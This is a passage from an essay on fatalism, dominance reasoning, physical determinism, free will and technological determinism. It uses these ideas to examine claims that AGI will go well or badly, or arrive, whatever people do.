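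Dropping the "whether" clause is often harmless. If a fireman is on the way whether Rose or Pearl lost a cat, then a fireman is on the way, regardless of what we know about the cats. But claims about what is likely or better change with what we know, so we can't always drop the clause from them.

Bledin also gives a numerical version of the air raid, in which survival is worth 100, death is worth −100, and taking precautions subtracts 1. There may be a large bomb, which kills you either way, a small bomb, which kills you only if you stay where you are, or no bomb. Each has a probability of one third, whatever you do. The expected value of taking precautions is (−101 + 99 + 99) / 3, or about 32, and the expected value of staying where you are is (−100 − 100 + 100) / 3, or about −33. Yet staying is better by 1 if we assume that you will die, and also if we assume that you will survive, so the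 fatalist's advice would suit someone who already knew which would happen.

Some philosophers would reject the argument at an earlier step. Nate Charlow, in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, finds it hard to accept Dummett's premise that precautions are pointless if you are not going to die. Reasonable precautions reduce your risk and may be the reason you survive.

The error in Cicero's original argument depends on what "whether or not" means. If steps 1 and 2 mean that the doctor makes no difference, nothing supports them, as Chrysippus saw. If they mean only that a man who is going to recover is going to recover, they are trivially true, but the conclusion doesn't follow.

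### Dominance reasoning

Decision theorists describe this error as a misuse of dominance reasoning. One option dominates another if it is better in every state the world might be in, so choosing it seems safe even when we don't know which state we are in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass or fail, so he is better off not studying. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass.

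The classic discussion is in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), which uses the example of nuclear disarmament. *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), a blog post on the book, sets it out. Suppose someone thinks that disarmament is better than having nuclear weapons if there is a war, and also better if there is peace. Disarmament then dominates, and there seems to be no need to estimate the probability of war. But nuclear weapons may deter attacks, so disarming could make war more likely. Jeffrey points out that the dominant act is the better one if we add the premise that the probabilities of war and peace are the same whichever act we choose. Supporters of disarmament could argue that the weapons increase the risk of accidental war enough to cancel out any deterrent effect. That may be true, but it is a claim about the causes of war, and the dominance argument gives no evidence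 for it.

Suppose precautions cost 5, a disaster costs 100, and the precautions reduce the probability of disaster from 40% to 10%.

| Choice | Loss if there is a disaster | Loss if there is no disaster | Probability of disaster | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take precautions | 105 | 5 | 10% | 15 |
| Skip precautions | 100 | 0 | 40% | 40 |

Suppose precautions cost 5, a disaster costs 100, and precautions reduce the probability of disaster from 40% to 10%. The expected loss is 0.1 × 105 + 0.9 × 5 = 15 with precautions and 0.4 × 100 = 40 without them, so precautions are worth taking even though skipping them saves 5 whether or not there is a disaster. If the probability of disaster were 40% either way, the expected losses would be 45 and 40, and skipping precautions would be the right choice. In general, precautions are worth taking if the reduction in probability multiplied by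 the cost of the disaster is more than the cost of the precautions. Here, any reduction of more than five percentage points is enough.

A fatalist may object that the real probability of disaster is always 0 or 1, because the outcome is already settled. To see why this doesn't help, imagine 100 people in this situation whose circumstances completely determine what would happen with and without precautions:

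- 10 will suffer a disaster either way.
- 60 will avoid one either way.
- 30 will suffer one only if they skip precautions.

The fatalist is right that precautions are useless or unnecessary for 70 of these people. But the other 30 avoid the disaster only if they take precautions, even if their choices are also fixed. Nobody knows in advance who those 30 are, so everyone has a reason to take precautions.

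The fatalist's argument leaves these people out because it divides the cases by how they end. Someone who takes precautions and avoids disaster counts as someone who was never going to suffer one, so the precautions look unnecessary. We can avoid this by dividing the cases by circumstances the choice doesn't affect, such as the size of the bomb in Bledin's example. Precautions are worse by 1 if there is a large bomb or no bomb, but better by 199 if the bomb is small. Neither option dominates, so we have to consider the probabilities.

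Jeffrey's premise is about probabilities, and an act can be associated with an outcome without causing it. People who call a doctor may be more likely to die within a month than people who don't, simply because they are more seriously ill, but that is no reason to avoid doctors. As Jim Joyce explains in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009), under causal decision theory people should choose actions that cause good outcomes, even if those actions are signs of bad outcomes that they don't cause. The sick man should therefore ask whether a doctor would improve his chances, whatever the death rate among people who call one.

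### Whether AGI will go well or badly regardless

The claim that AGI will go well or badly whatever we do can rest on the same mistake. The argument would be that safety work is unnecessary if AGI is going to go well and useless if it is going to go badly. This gives no reason to stop the work unless the probability of a good outcome is the same whatever people do. A confident forecast can't establish that, because someone who gives AGI a 90% chance of going well may be assuming that a great deal of safety work will be done. To find out whether the work matters, we need to compare a forecast that assumes it is done with one that assumes it isn't.

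To discuss how to test whether an act makes a difference, Dummett imagines a chief who dances to make the young men of his tribe brave on a lion hunt. The chief keeps dancing for two days after the hunt, while the party travels home. Dummett suggests asking him to dance when he already knows that the men were cowardly. If he can do so repeatedly, that is evidence against his belief that dancing makes them brave. If he can't dance on those occasions, dancing may not be something he can do whenever he chooses. A significant positive correlation between dancing and bravery would be reason enough to dance, even if dancing didn't work every time.

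Nobody can run this test on a future event, because we can't identify the occasions when it isn't going to happen without relying on what we intend to do. But we can still ask whether the outcome varies with what people do, and whether they are able to do it.

Nobody can repeat the arrival of AGI with and without safety work, so evidence that effort makes no difference would have to be less direct. Researchers might apply many different safety measures to some AI systems but not to otherwise similar ones, and find as many serious failures in both groups, even as the systems became more capable. The evidence would be stronger if they also found a cause that settles the outcome and that nobody can influence, like the large bomb in Bledin's example. They might show that no method can control a system above a certain level of ability and that nobody can stop people from building one. An optimist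 would need to show that such systems turn out safe however people build them.

The failure of one measure wouldn't show that all others would fail. Even if one company can't change the outcome because a rival would build AGI anyway, companies and governments acting together might be able to.

The worse the possible disaster, the harder it is to show that effort isn't worthwhile. In the worked example, evidence that precautions reduce the risk by less than five percentage points would be enough to justify skipping them. If the loss were a million instead of 100, the evidence would have to show a reduction of less than 0.0005 percentage points, and few experiments are that precise. But a measure could also increase the risk, as disarmament might by weakening deterrence. The outcome would then depend on what people do, and they would be better off without the measure.

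## Causal determinism and the power to choose

Even if an outcome depends on what people do, determinism implies that the laws of nature and the state of the world long before humans existed settle what they will do, including which precautions they take. Laplace wrote that we should regard the present state of the universe as the effect of its previous state and the cause of the next one. He imagined an intelligence that could calculate the future from complete knowledge of the present. Such an intelligence could therefore calculate every human decision in advance.

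*Superluminal Transformations and Indeterminism* (2026) lists two assumptions behind Laplace's determinism: the equations of motion have only one solution for each starting state, and the starting state is infinitely precise. Both are disputed, even for the Newtonian mechanics that inspired him.

### Whether physics is deterministic

The philosopher John Norton found a case in which Newton's equations have more than one solution, and Norton (2008), in *The Dome*, defends it against the charge of being "unphysical". A particle with no size rests exactly at the top of a frictionless dome. The shape of the dome makes the particle's acceleration proportional to the square root of r, its distance from the top along the surface:

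d²r/dt² = c√r

In one solution, r stays at zero forever. But the particle can sit still until any time T and then slide off, with r = (c²/144)(t − T)⁴. Differentiating this twice gives (c²/12)(t − T)², which equals c√r. At time T the speed and acceleration are both zero, so nothing sets the particle moving. Newton's laws don't determine when it leaves or in which direction.

The result changes if the object on the dome has a size, as real objects do. In *Finite Bodies on Norton's Dome*, Chen and Kuo (2026) replaced the particle with a rigid sphere and proved that it never starts moving by itself, however small it is. The sphere's centre follows a more gently curved path than a point on the surface does, so its acceleration is at most a fixed multiple of the distance r it has travelled. An object that starts at rest and obeys this limit stays at rest. The limit doesn't apply to the particle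 because its acceleration, √r, is larger than any fixed multiple of r when r is small enough. *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility* (2025) similarly concludes that the dome's indeterminism is consistent with Newton's laws but relies on idealizations that real objects don't satisfy. The dome therefore challenges the claim that Newton's equations are always deterministic, but gives no reason to expect real balls to roll off without a cause.

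In *Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics* (2018), the physicist Nicolas Gisin argues against the assumption of infinite precision. Under the earlier rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, each step deletes the first binary digit after the point and moves the others one place to the left. Whether the number is above or below one half after a billion steps therefore depends on a digit about a billion places along in the starting number. Gisin argues that a finite volume of space can hold only a finite amount of information, so in a real system that digit does not exist at the start and comes into existence later, by chance. This version of classical mechanics keeps the same equations and makes the same testable predictions as the usual one, so the success of classical physics supports both equally well. Gisin grants that one can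 also turn a theory that includes chance into a deterministic one by supposing that the starting state already contained the results of all later chance events.

Kwok (2020), in *Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?*, replies that Gisin confuses a physical quantity with the number that represents it. A pencil's length may be √2 in one unit and a whole number in another, so the endless digits belong to the description, not the pencil. But Kwok doesn't show that an exact length contains only finite information, and lists this as an open question. In *From Quantum Cryptography to Intuitionism and beyond* (2026), Gisin maintains that the temperature in Geneva ten years from now has no value yet, but says he does not know when such quantities acquire one.

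In *Indeterminism and classical mechanics*, the mathematician Alexander Givental (2026) calculated how soon tiny imprecisions would matter. He simulated a ball on a square billiard table, four metres wide, with a round obstacle of radius one metre in the middle. He then repeated the simulation with the radius increased by 10⁻³⁵ metres, a length below which physicists doubt that distances mean anything. The two paths became visibly different after 29 bounces off the obstacle, which took less than nine seconds at 20 metres per second. Friction would stop a real ball sooner, but it doesn't stop gas molecules, and he estimates that their paths lose physical meaning after about a hundred-millionth of a second.

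Givental concludes that the universe is "not predestined for a particular future". His calculation shows that we can't take the exact paths of classical mechanics literally. But a deeper theory might still be deterministic, and his reasons for thinking that nature is imprecise at small scales come from quantum physics.

In quantum mechanics, a wave function describes the state of a system and changes deterministically according to the Schrödinger equation. The standard theory gives only the probabilities of a measurement's possible results, and physicists disagree about what happens when someone gets one of them. In 2025 the journal *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers to ask which interpretation of the theory they favoured, and just over 1,100 answered. The figures below come from Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*.

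| Interpretation | What happens in a measurement | Is it deterministic? | Share who favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | The wave function collapses to one result by chance | No | 36% |
| Epistemic | The observer's information changes | It doesn't say | 17% |
| Many worlds | Every possible result occurs, each in its own branch | Yes, for all the branches together | 15% |
| Bohmian mechanics | A wave guides particles that always have exact positions | Yes | 7% |
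| Spontaneous collapse | The wave function collapses at random, with or without an observer | No | 4% |

Only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct, rather than adequate or useful. Three quarters expected a more complete theory to replace quantum theory.

If the many-worlds interpretation is correct, determinism doesn't guarantee a single answer to whether AGI will be built by 2040. Chance events on the atomic scale might affect the result, in which case AGI would exist by that date in some branches but not in others.

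Bohmian mechanics allows only one future. *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (2025) explains that the theory attributes quantum probabilities to our ignorance of exact starting conditions. But Crowther's *Another 100 Years of Quantum Interpretation?* (2025) notes that most theories of this kind modify only the quantum mechanics of particles moving much slower than light. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bohmian mechanics does not yet offer an alternative to the standard theories of quantum fields, and one proposal for extending it to quantum fields reintroduces chance.

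In *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) argue that the evidence already counts strongly against determinism. They interpret Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that a particle cannot have an exact position and an exact momentum at once. If so, the world never has a complete state from which a unique future could follow. As evidence, they cite the energy that remains in matter even at absolute zero. However, Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic theory, gives particles exact positions and velocities. Under a suitable assumption about how the positions are distributed, it predicts the same measurements as the standard theory, so the evidence they cite doesn't rule it out. Physicists currently don't know whether determinism is true, so it's worth asking what would follow for human choice if it were.

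### The Consequence Argument

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) that if determinism is true, nobody has any choice about anything. He reasoned that our acts would then be consequences of the laws of nature and the remote past. We have no choice about either, so we would have no choice about their consequences, including our own acts.

To state this precisely, let □p mean that p is necessarily true, and let Np mean that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about it. Van Inwagen used two rules:

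- Rule α: from □p, infer Np.
- Rule β: from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

Let P₀ be a complete description of the world at some time in the distant past. Sider, in *Van Inwagen’s Consequence Argument*, suggests the age of the dinosaurs. Let L be all the laws of nature, and P any truth at all, such as "the minister signed the treaty this morning". The argument is:

1. □((P₀ & L) → P). This is what determinism means.
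2. □(P₀ → (L → P)). This follows from 1 by logic.
3. N(P₀ → (L → P)). This follows from 2 by rule α.
4. NP₀. This is a premise: nobody has a choice about the remote past.
5. N(L → P). This follows from 3 and 4 by rule β.
6. NL. This is a premise: nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. NP. This follows from 5 and 6 by rule β.

Rule β transfers our lack of choice from the past and the laws to everything that follows from them. In 1996, Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to this seemingly obvious rule. As Hausmann (2025) explains in *How to Make Beta Better*, they first showed that α and β together imply another rule: if nobody has a choice about p and nobody has a choice about q, then nobody has a choice about "p and q". Then they imagined someone who could have tossed a coin but didn't. Nobody had a choice about the coin's not landing heads, because nobody can make a tossed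 coin land heads. Nobody had a choice about its not landing tails either. But the person did have a choice about its landing neither way, since tossing it would have made it land heads or tails.

The counterexample depends on what we say about coins that nobody tosses. According to *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022), β is valid on Stalnaker's theory of conditionals. On that theory, either the coin would have landed heads if tossed or it would have landed tails if tossed. If it would have landed heads, the person could have made "the coin did not land heads" false just by tossing it.

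Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and redefined N. Np now means that p is true and that nobody has ever been able to do anything such that, if they had done it, p might have been false. The coin is no longer a counterexample, because if someone had tossed it, it might have landed heads. Hausmann argues that the revised rule is valid under standard principles for reasoning about what would or might have happened. He leaves open whether the two premises are true under the new definition.

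David Lewis's *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981) had already given a reason to doubt the premise about laws. Suppose determinism is true and a man leaves his hand on his desk. Lewis held that the man could have raised it, but that if he had, either the laws or the whole of the past would have been different. Lewis thought the past would have been the same until shortly before the movement, when a small event, perhaps in the man's brain, would have broken one of our actual laws. In that alternative world, our law would not have been a law.

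This may seem to give the man a superhuman power, so Lewis separated two claims:

- He is able to do something such that, if he did it, a law would have been broken.
- He is able to break a law, or to cause an event that breaks one.

Lewis accepted the weaker claim and rejected the stronger one. Raising a hand doesn't itself break a law, and it wouldn't have caused the exception, because the exception would have come earlier. Throwing a stone faster than light, by contrast, would itself break a law.

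The weaker claim implies that someone can act in such a way that a law would have been false, which is enough to deny step 6 on van Inwagen's revised definition. So the new definition may repair the logic, but it makes the premise about laws harder to defend. An incompatibilist, who thinks determinism rules out free choice, can reply that Lewis's man needs an exception to the laws before he can raise his hand, and that he can't bring one about. Whether he is "able" to raise it then depends on whether ability requires that the exact past and laws allow the act, or only requires things like a working arm and no restraints.

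Other philosophers question the premise about the past. The encyclopedia entry notes that the known deterministic theories in physics work in both directions, so the state of the world today determines what happened in the time of the dinosaurs just as much as the reverse. But this symmetry doesn't show that anyone has a choice about dinosaurs. Someone who rejects the premise still has to explain why we seem able to affect only the future.

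### Choice in a determined world

Compatibilists think people can have real choices even if determinism is true. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Daniel Dennett starts from the observation that evolution has produced animals that detect dangers and avoid them. They could do this in a deterministic world too. Dennett argues that avoiding a blow means preventing one that would otherwise have landed, which determinism allows. This is his reply to the objection that someone who was always going to duck a ball avoided nothing, because the ball was never going to hit them.

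He also has an account of "could have done otherwise". Suppose two chess programs play many games on a deterministic computer, and one of them loses a game that it could have saved by castling. If we restart the computer in exactly the same state, the program will lose in the same way. But to find out whether it is capable of castling in such positions, we would look at similar games, not exact repetitions. If it often castles in those, it had the ability and failed to use it. This is how we usually judge abilities, including those of people and governments. Incompatibilists reply that a person who is to blame for a decision must have been able to decide otherwise in the actual circumstances, not just in slightly different ones.

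In *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019), Christian List argues that alternatives exist at the level of agents even if they don't exist at the level of particles. Psychology describes people in terms of beliefs, aims and options, and many different arrangements of particles can correspond to the same psychological state. Suppose two arrangements both correspond to a woman who is undecided between tea and coffee. By the laws of physics, one leads to her choosing tea and the other to her choosing coffee. Her psychological state is therefore compatible with either choice, even though the physics is deterministic.

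A critic can object that if the woman is in s₁, she was never going to choose coffee, and calling both choices possible just leaves out information. List replies that we have no better way to explain human behaviour than in terms of agents and their options, so we should take those options to be as real as anything else in our best theories. But two possible results aren't enough for choice, since a die also has several if we describe it without its exact position and speed. List therefore also requires that the woman act on her intentions and that they cause what she does. A critic could also restate the Consequence Argument across the two levels, because the physical past and the physical laws together still entail that she chooses tea.

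A third account concerns only what people need in order to deliberate. Someone choosing between two jobs doesn't need to know that the laws of nature permit both choices. It may be enough that they don't yet know which one they will choose. Van Inwagen raised a difficulty for this idea with the case of someone in a room with two doors who knows that one is locked but not which. That person doesn't know which door they will leave by, but can't sensibly deliberate about it. The philosopher Derk Pereboom answers that deliberation also requires a belief that the decision will make a difference. The person in the room lacks that belief, because the lock determines which way they leave. The person choosing between jobs can have it even if determinism is true. Similarly, a government can deliberate about restricting AI training as long as it hasn't yet settled what to do and has reason to think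 that its decision would affect the result.

### Chance and control

Pereboom doesn't think this is enough for moral responsibility. In *Living without Free Will* (2001), he describes a man called Plum who kills someone for selfish reasons, in four versions of the story:

- Neuroscientists control his brain states from moment to moment and make him reason selfishly.
- Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason that way.
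- His family and community trained him to do so when he was too young to resist.
- He grew up normally in a deterministic world.

In each version, Plum acts on his own desires and can respond to reasons. Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not to blame in the first version, and that no difference between one version and the next is large enough to make him responsible. He concludes that Plum isn't to blame in the last version either. Some compatibilists reply that the last version is different because Plum's actions have ordinary causes and nobody is using him for their own purposes. Others argue that if Plum meets all the conditions for responsible action, he is to blame even in the first version.

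Robert Kane thinks that people have the kind of freedom that determinism rules out. In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), he gives the example of a businesswoman who sees an assault on her way to an important meeting. She wants both to help the victim and to get to the meeting. Kane suggests that she is making two efforts at once, and that the conflict amplifies chance events in her brain, so that it is undetermined which effort succeeds. Whichever succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. Choices like this shape a person's character, and people can then be responsible for later acts that their character determines.

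The usual objection is that chance adds no control. Two businesswomen could be exactly alike up to the moment of decision, with the same reasons and efforts, and yet one stops to help and the other walks on. Nothing about either of them explains the difference, so it looks like luck. Similarly, a company could connect its board's voting machine to a uranium atom, so that the board approved a project only if the atom decayed within the hour. More than one future would be possible, but the directors would have less control over the project than before. Kane can answer that his businesswoman, unlike the directors, is trying to bring about each of the possible results. This may make her responsible for what she does, but it doesn't give her control over which effort succeeds.

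Potter and colleagues agree that adding random events to an otherwise deterministic brain doesn't help. They argue that physical states are indefinite everywhere, so the microscopic laws always leave many futures possible. In their view, we should ask how a person prevents all the unwanted possibilities and does what they decided to do, rather than where freedom comes from. This is also a better question for the board. But if the laws of physics fix the probability of each possible result, Potter and colleagues still have to explain how a person's decisions can influence which one occurs.

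Neither determinism nor chance settles whether people can control AI development. If determinism means that no one has a choice, that applies equally to labs that build AGI and labs that decide not to.

### Why a determined future can be unforeseeable

Even in a deterministic world, nobody can always announce correctly what will happen, however much information and computing power they have. A simple machine with a keypad and a lamp shows why. If someone types in the forecast "on", the lamp stays off, and if they type in "off", it lights up. The machine is completely deterministic, and anyone who knows how it works can say what it will do after each forecast, but nobody can type in a correct forecast.

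Let f be the forecast, with 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". The lamp's state is 1 − f, so a correct forecast would need f = 1 − f. The only solution is f = ½, and the lamp has no such state. If the machine had a dimmer and set the brightness to 1 − f, a forecast of half brightness would be correct. A forecast can therefore affect its own outcome and still be accurate.

The machine is a problem only for predictors whose forecasts affect what they predict. Someone who writes down a forecast and keeps it away from the keypad can still be right. Laplace's intelligence could avoid the problem by observing the universe from outside. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), the philosopher Jenann Ismael uses machines like this one to argue that no intelligence within a deterministic universe could do what Laplace imagined. People can also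 behave like the machine. A government that reads a forecast of AGI in 2037 may act to prevent it, and the forecast may then be wrong even if the laws of nature determined every step.

Karl Popper gave a different argument, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His target was the idea that history follows laws that would allow social scientists to predict its course. Slightly shortened, it goes:

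1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.

Popper supported the second step, which is the important one, by arguing that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results. His basic idea was that nobody can know today what we will only discover tomorrow. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this with the wheel. Someone in the Stone Age who predicted its invention in detail would have to explain what a wheel is, and would have invented it by doing so.

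Popper later used related arguments against determinism in *The Open Universe* (1982), where he defined determinism in terms of predictability. These arguments don't work against determinism as a claim about natural law, because determinism in that sense doesn't imply predictability.

The argument rules out fewer technology forecasts than it may seem to. It applies most clearly to the content of future discoveries. If AGI requires an idea that nobody has had yet, no forecaster can describe that idea or check how close anyone is to it. But people can predict that someone will achieve a goal without knowing how. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for at least ten years. He was roughly right, although he couldn't have described all the manufacturing methods that would make it possible. Similarly,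 someone who predicts that AGI will be built by 2040 is predicting what a system will be able to do, not how it will work.

Popper wrote that his argument did not rule out every kind of social prediction. But predictions that don't specify a method can easily fail if nobody finds one. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that within two decades someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy. Twenty years later, there was still no fusion power station. A forecast that extends a trend in AI is more reliable if known methods are enough to continue the trend.

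Popper's argument also counts against confident claims that nobody will ever be able to control AGI or verify an agreement not to build it, because these are predictions about future knowledge too. A proof that some method is impossible could support them, but the fact that nobody has found a method yet could not. Moore and Bhabha both predicted what researchers would achieve without knowing how they would do it. We can't learn from Popper's argument why one was right and the other wrong; for that, we need evidence about how technologies develop.

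## Whether technology develops along a set path

Technological determinism is the usual name for the view that technology follows a path of its own. Academics use the term mostly to criticise other people's work, and it covers several claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), treats it as a family of claims that give more weight than rival theories to technology's tendencies to develop autonomously and to shape society.

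Either of these tendencies can exist without the other. Inventions might arrive in a set order while societies put them to different uses. Britain gave its early television service to a public corporation and the United States left it to commercial networks, though the televisions worked in much the same way. A government might also choose freely which technology to fund and then find that it changes the country in ways nobody chose. Marx was making a claim about technology's effects on society when he wrote that the hand-mill gives us feudal lords and the steam-mill industrial capitalists. The claim that AGI is coming whatever anyone does is instead about whether people can decide what to build.

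In 1990 another political scientist, Bruce Bimber, separated three things that people mean by the term:

- The past and the laws of nature allow only one course of technological development.
- Societies choose technologies for efficiency and productivity alone, and no longer weigh these against other values.
- Technologies have effects that nobody intended and nobody can fully control.

Bimber thought only the first should be called determinism. The second describes a habit that a society could change. The third is true of many technologies, but people could still have chosen not to build them.

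Dafoe argues that determinists and their critics can both be right because they look at different scales. A historian who follows one laboratory for three years sees arguments, accidents and personal decisions, while someone who compares continents over five thousand years sees farming, metalworking, writing and states appear again and again. Determinist claims tend to look truer at the larger scale. That could be only because a broad view leaves out details, so Dafoe also proposes a mechanism to explain the pattern.

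### How competition could set the path

Dafoe calls the mechanism military–economic adaptationism. In outline:

1. New technologies appear, and some of them increase a society's wealth or fighting power.
2. Societies that use them gain on societies that don't.
3. The stronger societies conquer the weaker ones, take over their markets or frighten them into copying.
4. In time, most surviving societies use the technology, whatever their members originally wanted.

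Japan is an example of copying. Its rulers had tightly restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries when American warships arrived in 1853 to demand access to its ports. After 1868 a new government built railways, shipyards and a conscript army, largely to avoid falling under Western control. Japanese leaders made real decisions, but keeping the country as it was had become very dangerous.

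The effect depends on the timescale because small differences in growth compound. Suppose two neighbouring countries are equally rich, and one adopts a technology that makes it grow one per cent a year faster than the other. After ten years the adopter is about 10% richer, a gap its neighbour can ignore. After a century it is 2.7 times as rich, and after two centuries 7.3 times. Someone studying a single decade would therefore find that the neighbour was free to decline the technology, even if hardly any country that declined it kept its power over two centuries.

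The mechanism is weak where a country has no serious rivals, or where the advantage takes generations to appear. It gives no reason to expect one technology over another that is about equally useful. It also favours whatever brings wealth and power, so a technology could spread even if everyone would be happier without it. And it depends on differences between rivals, since none of them falls behind if they all decline a technology.

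### Choices about design

Sociologists called social constructivists hold that people's interests and disputes shape technology. Their best-known case is the bicycle, which Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker described in 1984. In the 1870s athletic young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and daring, while many women and older riders thought it dangerous. These groups wanted different machines, so engineers could not simply look for the best one. Makers of air-filled tyres first offered them as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists didn't want one and laughed at the tyres until riders who used them started winning races. The tyre succeeded once people saw it as a way to go faster.

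The historian David Noble studied how American industry automated machine tools after the Second World War. A machine could either record a skilled worker's movements and repeat them, or follow instructions written by programmers in an office. Industry chose office programming, with heavy funding from the Air Force. Noble argued that managers preferred it partly because it took control of the work away from the machinists. A determinist can reply that office programming was also better suited to complicated aircraft parts.

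Neither case shows that people could have avoided bicycles or automated machine tools altogether. Dafoe accepts the constructivists' findings and fits them into a broader theory in which people choose among versions of a technology for many reasons, including military and economic competition. Dotson (2015), a critic of determinism, is more interested in the social processes that lead people to believe a technology is unavoidable. He finds the same thinking in calls for "permissionless innovation", the idea that inventors shouldn't need anyone's approval.

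Design choices can matter a great deal even if the general type of technology was always going to appear. Barnett and colleagues begin their essay with the choice between AI tools that assist workers and AI agents that replace them, which they call a false choice. Evidence that some kind of advanced AI is coming is not enough to support that claim.

### The tech tree

Their argument combines competition with a theory of invention:

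1. Each technology depends on earlier ones. Nobody could invent the telescope before learning to grind lenses.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, someone soon makes the invention, and often several people make it independently.
3. Societies with no contact arrive at the same basic technologies when they face similar problems.
4. So there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and people discover it rather than choose it.
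5. When a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, attempts to prevent its development fail.
6. AI that fully replaces human workers offers such advantages, so someone will build it.

A tech tree, a term from gaming, is a chart of which technologies depend on which others. Barnett and colleagues say that humanity did not design the real one. But such a tree only partly determines the order of events. If two inventions both need electricity and neither needs the other, either can come first. Ten inventions that all need electricity but not one another could arrive in 3,628,800 different orders. Luke Drago makes this point about AI and security in *Technocalvinism*. People don't need bigger arrows to build bigger shields, so they can work on defences before the weapons exist. Step 1 therefore doesn't support the essay's claim that humanity will develop technologies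 in "roughly the same order" regardless of its choices.

Barnett and colleagues give several examples for step 2. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found how to make aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through it, which is still how the world's aluminium is produced. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice of an invention in progress, for an almost identical design. The patent office recorded Bell's papers as the day's fifth filing and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937.

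These cases are good evidence that the inventions didn't depend on any one inventor, but weaker evidence that they didn't depend on the inventors' society. Bell and Gray were both trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire, in a country with a large telegraph industry and a patent system that rewarded success. Those conditions would have existed without Bell.

Barnett and colleagues also say that invention follows quickly once it becomes possible. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, studied how soon many inventions were made after they became possible. Of those made after 1900, 75% came within ten years, according to a summary of his work on the blog (Roughly) Daily. But 30 inventions, all but one of them made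 before 1900, took more than a century. The ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them.

The waits seem to have become shorter, which supports Barnett and colleagues, at least for modern technology. But such a survey can't include inventions that are already possible but haven't been made, so it makes the typical wait look shorter than it is, especially for recent inventions.

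### The Aztecs and the wheel

To test whether technology depends on a society's institutions, we need societies that developed separately. Barnett and colleagues compare the Aztecs with the Spaniards who reached Mexico in 1519. The two societies had developed separately for more than ten thousand years, yet both had irrigated farming, cities laid out on a grid, money, dyed cotton clothing, monumental stone buildings and a monarch with tax officials.

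They also list the wheel among the technologies that distant civilisations invented independently. Drago replies that people in Mexico before the conquest put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built a paved causeway more than sixty miles long but had no carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals. Drago doubts it, because people can push wheelbarrows and handcarts, and the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. He concludes that either societies have some choice over which technologies to pursue or they don't always find the best one. His other examples include the Roman recipe for concrete, which was lost for nearly two thousand years, and the many peoples in Africa, Asia and the Americas who never formed states.

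Mexico has plenty of wheels today because the Spaniards brought the cart when they conquered the country, not because Mexicans invented it a second time. A determinist can cite the conquest as a good example of Dafoe's mechanism, in which a society with more powerful technology displaces another, but it is weak evidence that societies converge independently.

It also ended the experiment, so nobody knows whether the Aztecs would have built carts, smelted iron or made guns by 2000 if no European ships had come. Historians have only a few separate histories to compare, and hardly any stayed separate past the sixteenth century. None includes a second, isolated invention of the computer, so comparing them provides much better evidence about farming and cities than about AI.

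### Counting multiple discoveries

Sociologists have long tried to count independent inventions of the same thing instead of relying on examples like the telephone. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, under the title "Are Inventions Inevitable?". According to Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*, the list had 148 entries, and they thought they could extend it considerably. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had examined more than 260 such cases, which he called multiples.

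Merton went further than his evidence and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He noted that Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist, left many discoveries unpublished and that others later made the same ones. Merton suggested that many discoveries have only one discoverer because the first publication kept others from making them independently. Brooke, a historian of science, finds this one of Merton's more plausible arguments, since scientists hurry to publish as though others were about to make the same discovery. The problem with this argument is that it lets a discovery made once support the theory as much as a discovery made twice.

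The law professor Mark Lemley says in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. Kevin Kelly (2010) argues that if technology converges as evolution does, a replay of history would produce the same inventions in a very similar order.

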